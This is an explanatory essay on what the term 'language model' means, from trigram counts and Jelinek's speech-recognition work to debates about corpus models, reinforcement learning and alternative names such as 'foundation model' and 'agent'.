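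A model that counts sequences of n words is called an n-gram model. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "cup of tea" 400 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.4 after "cup of". But a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, and most of them never occur in any collection of text. Developers therefore combined these counts with the counts for pairs and single words.

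In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that such counts cannot identify grammatical sentences. His example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical although nobody would have had a reason to write it before. *Inaccessible Neural Language Models Could Reinvigorate Linguistic Nativism* (2023) describes how his criticism held back statistical work on language until speech recognition revived it in the 1970s.

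Frederick Jelinek, who led the speech group at IBM, described the task as finding the words W that best explain a recording A. The program looks for the W that maximises

P(A | W) · P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words match the sound. Jelinek used the name "language model" for the component that supplies the second factor. "I want two tickets" and "I want too tickets" sound identical, so only the language model can distinguish them. The name separated this component from the one that handled sound, and using it didn't require believing that the component understood English. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) traces the main method behind today's large models to Jelinek's group.

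Trigrams were still the dominant kind of language model in 2003, when MIT taught the course behind OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling*. Some researchers thought these models contained too little language. Jelinek and Chelba, in *Putting Language into Language Modeling*, used a grammatical analysis of the sentence so far to help predict the next word. Neural language models eventually became dominant instead. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published one that represented each word as a list of numbers, so that it could treat similar words alike. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, gives the example of "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs", which a neural model can connect but an n-gram model can't, because they have no words in common.

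*A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2022) quotes a narrower definition from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller: "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". Both this definition and Jelinek's cover a base model, but only Jelinek's covers the same network after reinforcement learning, because it depends on what a system calculates rather than how developers trained it.

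### Tokens that are not words

In September 2024 Karpathy complained that large language models have little to do with language and that the name is only historical. He described them as a general technology for statistically modelling streams of tokens. A token can stand for a piece of text, but it can just as easily stand for a piece of an image, a snippet of sound, an action or a molecule. He suggested "Autoregressive Transformers" as a better name. "Autoregressive" means each output becomes part of the input for the next step.

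He is right that the method is general, and even a network trained on text can sometimes compress images and audio. But his proposed name leaves out Mamba networks, which can learn much the same things from the same text, and diffusion language models, which do not generate their tokens in order. It also includes a Transformer trained only on molecules, which could not answer a simple question.

What a chatbot knows still depends heavily on natural language. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama 2, which was trained on about two trillion tokens. Of these, 89.70 per cent were English and 8.38 per cent were code or text in no identified language. All other languages shared the remaining 2 per cent. Italian had about 0.11 per cent, or some 2 billion tokens, and Meta warned that the model's performance outside English "remains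 fragile". Language therefore supplied most of what Llama 2 could learn, and the mix of languages limited what it could do well.

Since Llama 2 was released in 2023, developers have added more images, sound and records of software at work to their training data. Ordinary language may therefore make up a smaller share of a current model's data, though developers seldom publish the proportions. They could test how much a chatbot's ability depends on language by changing the training data, but whether a network for molecules should be called a "language model" depends on how the term is defined.

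### A language or a collection of text?

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021) proposes the name "corpus model". A corpus is a collection of text, and what a network learns depends on the text its developers choose. GPT-3's developers, for example, got worse results from unfiltered web pages than from filtered ones. Filters often favour pages that resemble Wikipedia or books, and Veres suspects that this brings in a standard of correct grammar "by the back door". The new name would also make bias less surprising, since we expect different collections of text to have different biases.

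Veres's main argument is that the neural networks that succeed with English also write computer code, and programming languages have grammatical rules that their designers write down. In one early test, only about 3 per cent of a model's programs for beginners' problems failed because of syntax errors, although even the best model passed less than 15 per cent of the checks on what the programs did. Since these networks can succeed with languages that have grammatical rules, their success with English is not evidence that human language does not depend on such rules, as some researchers had taken it to be.

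This is a good reason not to treat a network's success as evidence against grammar, but it does not show that the network has learned only its corpus. A network that writes valid code may have learned the rules. Veres allows for this but thinks we would learn nothing new about language from such a network. Veres also concluded that models had little or no grasp of what code does. That conclusion is out of date, because models now repair faults in real software.

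Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, replies to Veres that a perfect model of a corpus would just recite it, which developers try to prevent. Developers test models on tasks outside the training text and use the results to decide how to train the next one. For instance, one team dropped a sentence-matching exercise from the training of the model BERT because it lowered scores on language tests. Grindrod adds that fine-tuning uses other data, but this point is weaker because the extra examples are just a second corpus. Better evidence is that Llama 2 7B compressed BBC articles written after its training almost as well as earlier ones, so it must have learned patterns that its corpus shares with other writing.

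Nissim describes several "Italian" models that began as English-heavy Llama models. Their developers tuned them on instructions that another model had written in English and GPT-3.5 had translated. Developers often test such models on translated questions too. For example, the answer to the English question "What is your hallux?" is "big toe", but Italian uses *alluce* for both, so the translated question contains its own answer. A high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model has learned Italian as Italians use it. Nissim contrasts these models with GePpeTto, a small model from 2020 trained only on Italian text, whose developers asked native speakers how natural its sentences sounded.

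Linguists disagree partly because they mean different things by "language". Chomsky distinguished the internal system in a speaker's mind from the external language a community shares. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, study the internal system. In their view, the mind builds nested structures of phrases, whereas a language model only analyses strings of words. They write that children cannot learn a rule based purely on word order, such as one that always puts "not" after the third word. They argue that language models learn impossible languages with such rules just as well as real ones.

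An earlier study by Julie Kallini and colleagues found that models learned English better than impossible versions of it. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the models did worst on randomly shuffled words, which have no structure and so are not a language. They also cite two studies in which models did about as well on reversed English as on normal English. But an ideal predictor would need exactly the same number of bits in both directions, because we can multiply out the probability of a string from either end. Equal results suggest that a network lacks the restrictions that Bolhuis and colleagues attribute to children, but it may still have learned English very well.

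Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reject the idea that a system trained on strings can only represent strings. They point out that people learn to speak from a continuous stream of sound, and nobody concludes that people know only sound patterns. They cite experiments in which researchers found nested grammatical structure inside language models and changed it to see how the output responded. They also accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and that linguistic theory still gives the best account of human grammar. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects to judging models by how well they fit one particular theory of grammar.

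Borchmann avoids the problem by adopting the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write. Under this definition, a corpus is a sample of a language, and a model of the corpus is an attempt to model the whole language. This answers the objection to the name but not the concern about data, because a sample can be badly unbalanced.

Much of this dispute would disappear if everyone said which kind of language they meant. Experiments can test whether a network contains nested grammatical structure and which artificial languages are hard for it to learn. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) take a middle position in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*. They think language models can show how a grammar could be learned, but do not yet explain how people actually learn one.

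### After reinforcement learning

During pre-training, a network's probabilities estimate how text continues. Suppose many web pages discuss a trick question, and 70 per cent of them give the same wrong answer while the rest give the right one. A base model minimises its loss by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward equals the probability of the right answer, so training pushes that probability towards 1. The network still produces probabilities, but they no longer estimate how often people write each answer.

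The strongest point in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a blog essay from May 2026, is its claim that after reinforcement learning, a model makes choices that lead to good outcomes instead of trying to predict any particular token. The essay compares the model to a driver, who makes one turn at a time but has usually planned the route first. The individual turns reveal little about that planning.

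The essay makes two other points that also apply before reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the calculations for each token affect the predictions for many later tokens, so training favors calculations that help predict more than the next word. Models also plan ahead when they write rhyming verse. Researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model represented possible rhymes before writing the line that ended with one, and that altering those representations could change the line. They studied a finished model, so the experiment does not show which stage of training produced the planning.

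The essay contains no measurements, and it goes too far when it credits reinforcement learning with much of the intelligent behaviour in current models. The experiments on small models show that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on what the base model could already do. A reader commenting below the essay similarly argues that the models' uneven skills still reflect the data available for training.

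Many training recipes also deliberately keep the model close to where it started. InstructGPT's developers, for example, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the new probabilities moved away from the old ones. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability and r(y) is the reward. With β = 0.5, the right answer to the trick question rises from 0.30 to 0.76 instead of to 1. The habits of the people who wrote the web pages still influence the trained model.

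The trained network is still a language model under Jelinek's definition, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives a probability for any string, but under Bender and Koller's it stopped being one when training began to use rewards. Experiments can't show which definition is right, though they can measure how far the output has moved from ordinary text. Fine-tuned models are worse general compressors than base models, and Nissim cites research suggesting that base models also capture human behaviour in interactions better than aligned models do. Nissim suggests that extensive alignment may make models "somewhat less 'Language Models'".

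### Does it "merely" model language?

The name "language model" describes what a system was trained to do, not how it does it. Training rewards results, and very different internal methods can produce the same results. For example, Liu and colleagues trained networks with the same objective of predicting planets' motion, but one continued ellipses and another calculated forces. The name is therefore not evidence for what some people infer from it, that such a system only imitates language and so cannot reason, plan or know anything about the world.

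The phrase "just a Markov model" has the same weakness, because the label doesn't describe how a model calculates its probabilities. A Markov model in this sense predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of previous ones. Shalizi points out that large language models technically belong to this class, because each has a maximum context length. With LaMDA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a table covering every context of ten tokens would need about 10⁴⁵ rows, so a network has to use some other method, which could be anything from matching familiar phrases to carrying out a calculation.

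Some conclusions do follow from the form of the model. Shalizi's example is a source of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. Predicting it only requires remembering whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. A model with a fixed context can't determine this when the run is longer than the context, however well its developers train it. A scaffold can supply the missing memory by keeping a note of whether the run is odd or even.

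This last objection is more about facts than about the name. Someone who thinks a system merely models language will expect it to fail at tasks that need more than familiar phrasing, and researchers can test that prediction whatever they call the system.

### The alternatives

The table applies the main alternative names to a base model, a chatbot and an agent with tools. In several cases, the name fits only the network, not the software around it.

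| Name | Base model | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, by Jelinek's definition | Yes | The network only | The network only |
| Language model, by Bender and Koller's definition | Yes | No | No |
| Foundation model | Yes | The network, before or after adaptation | The network only |
| Frontier model | If it is among the most capable | If its network is among the most capable | The network, on the same condition |
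| Reasoning model | Usually not | If its network has trained to reason at length | The network, on the same condition |
| Agent | No | Not if it only replies | Yes |
| AI system | Once software runs it | Yes | Yes |

Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The term also covers models of images and other data, so it avoids Karpathy's objection. It emphasises what developers can build on a network, but does not distinguish a base model from one that has had months of further training.

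"Frontier model" describes how a model ranks against other models. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 and is far behind it now, although its weights are the same. The term is useful for rules that apply only to the most capable models, but it leaves out smaller and older models that work the same way.

"Reasoning model" usually means a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Asking GPT-3 to show its working would not make it a reasoning model. The name reflects what later training adds but not what tools add, and it excludes chatbots that answer directly.

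"Agent" covers the whole arrangement of network, tools and repeated actions, but it doesn't specify what is inside, so a chess program that plays online could also qualify. "AI system" also includes the scaffold, but it is even broader and covers spam filters. Someone in an online discussion suggested "neuro-scaffold AI", which refers to both the network and the software around it but is awkward to say.

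"Large language model" will probably survive because "LLM" is short and familiar. A commenter on *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* (Liberman, 2026) expects the abbreviation's brevity to keep it in use, but thinks "agent" might eventually replace it. Another commenter reported that a colleague in IT had wrongly corrected him, saying that LLM stands for "Language Learning Model".

Usually it is enough to say which part one means. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share their weights but not their safeguards, so they are one language model in Jelinek's sense but two AI systems.
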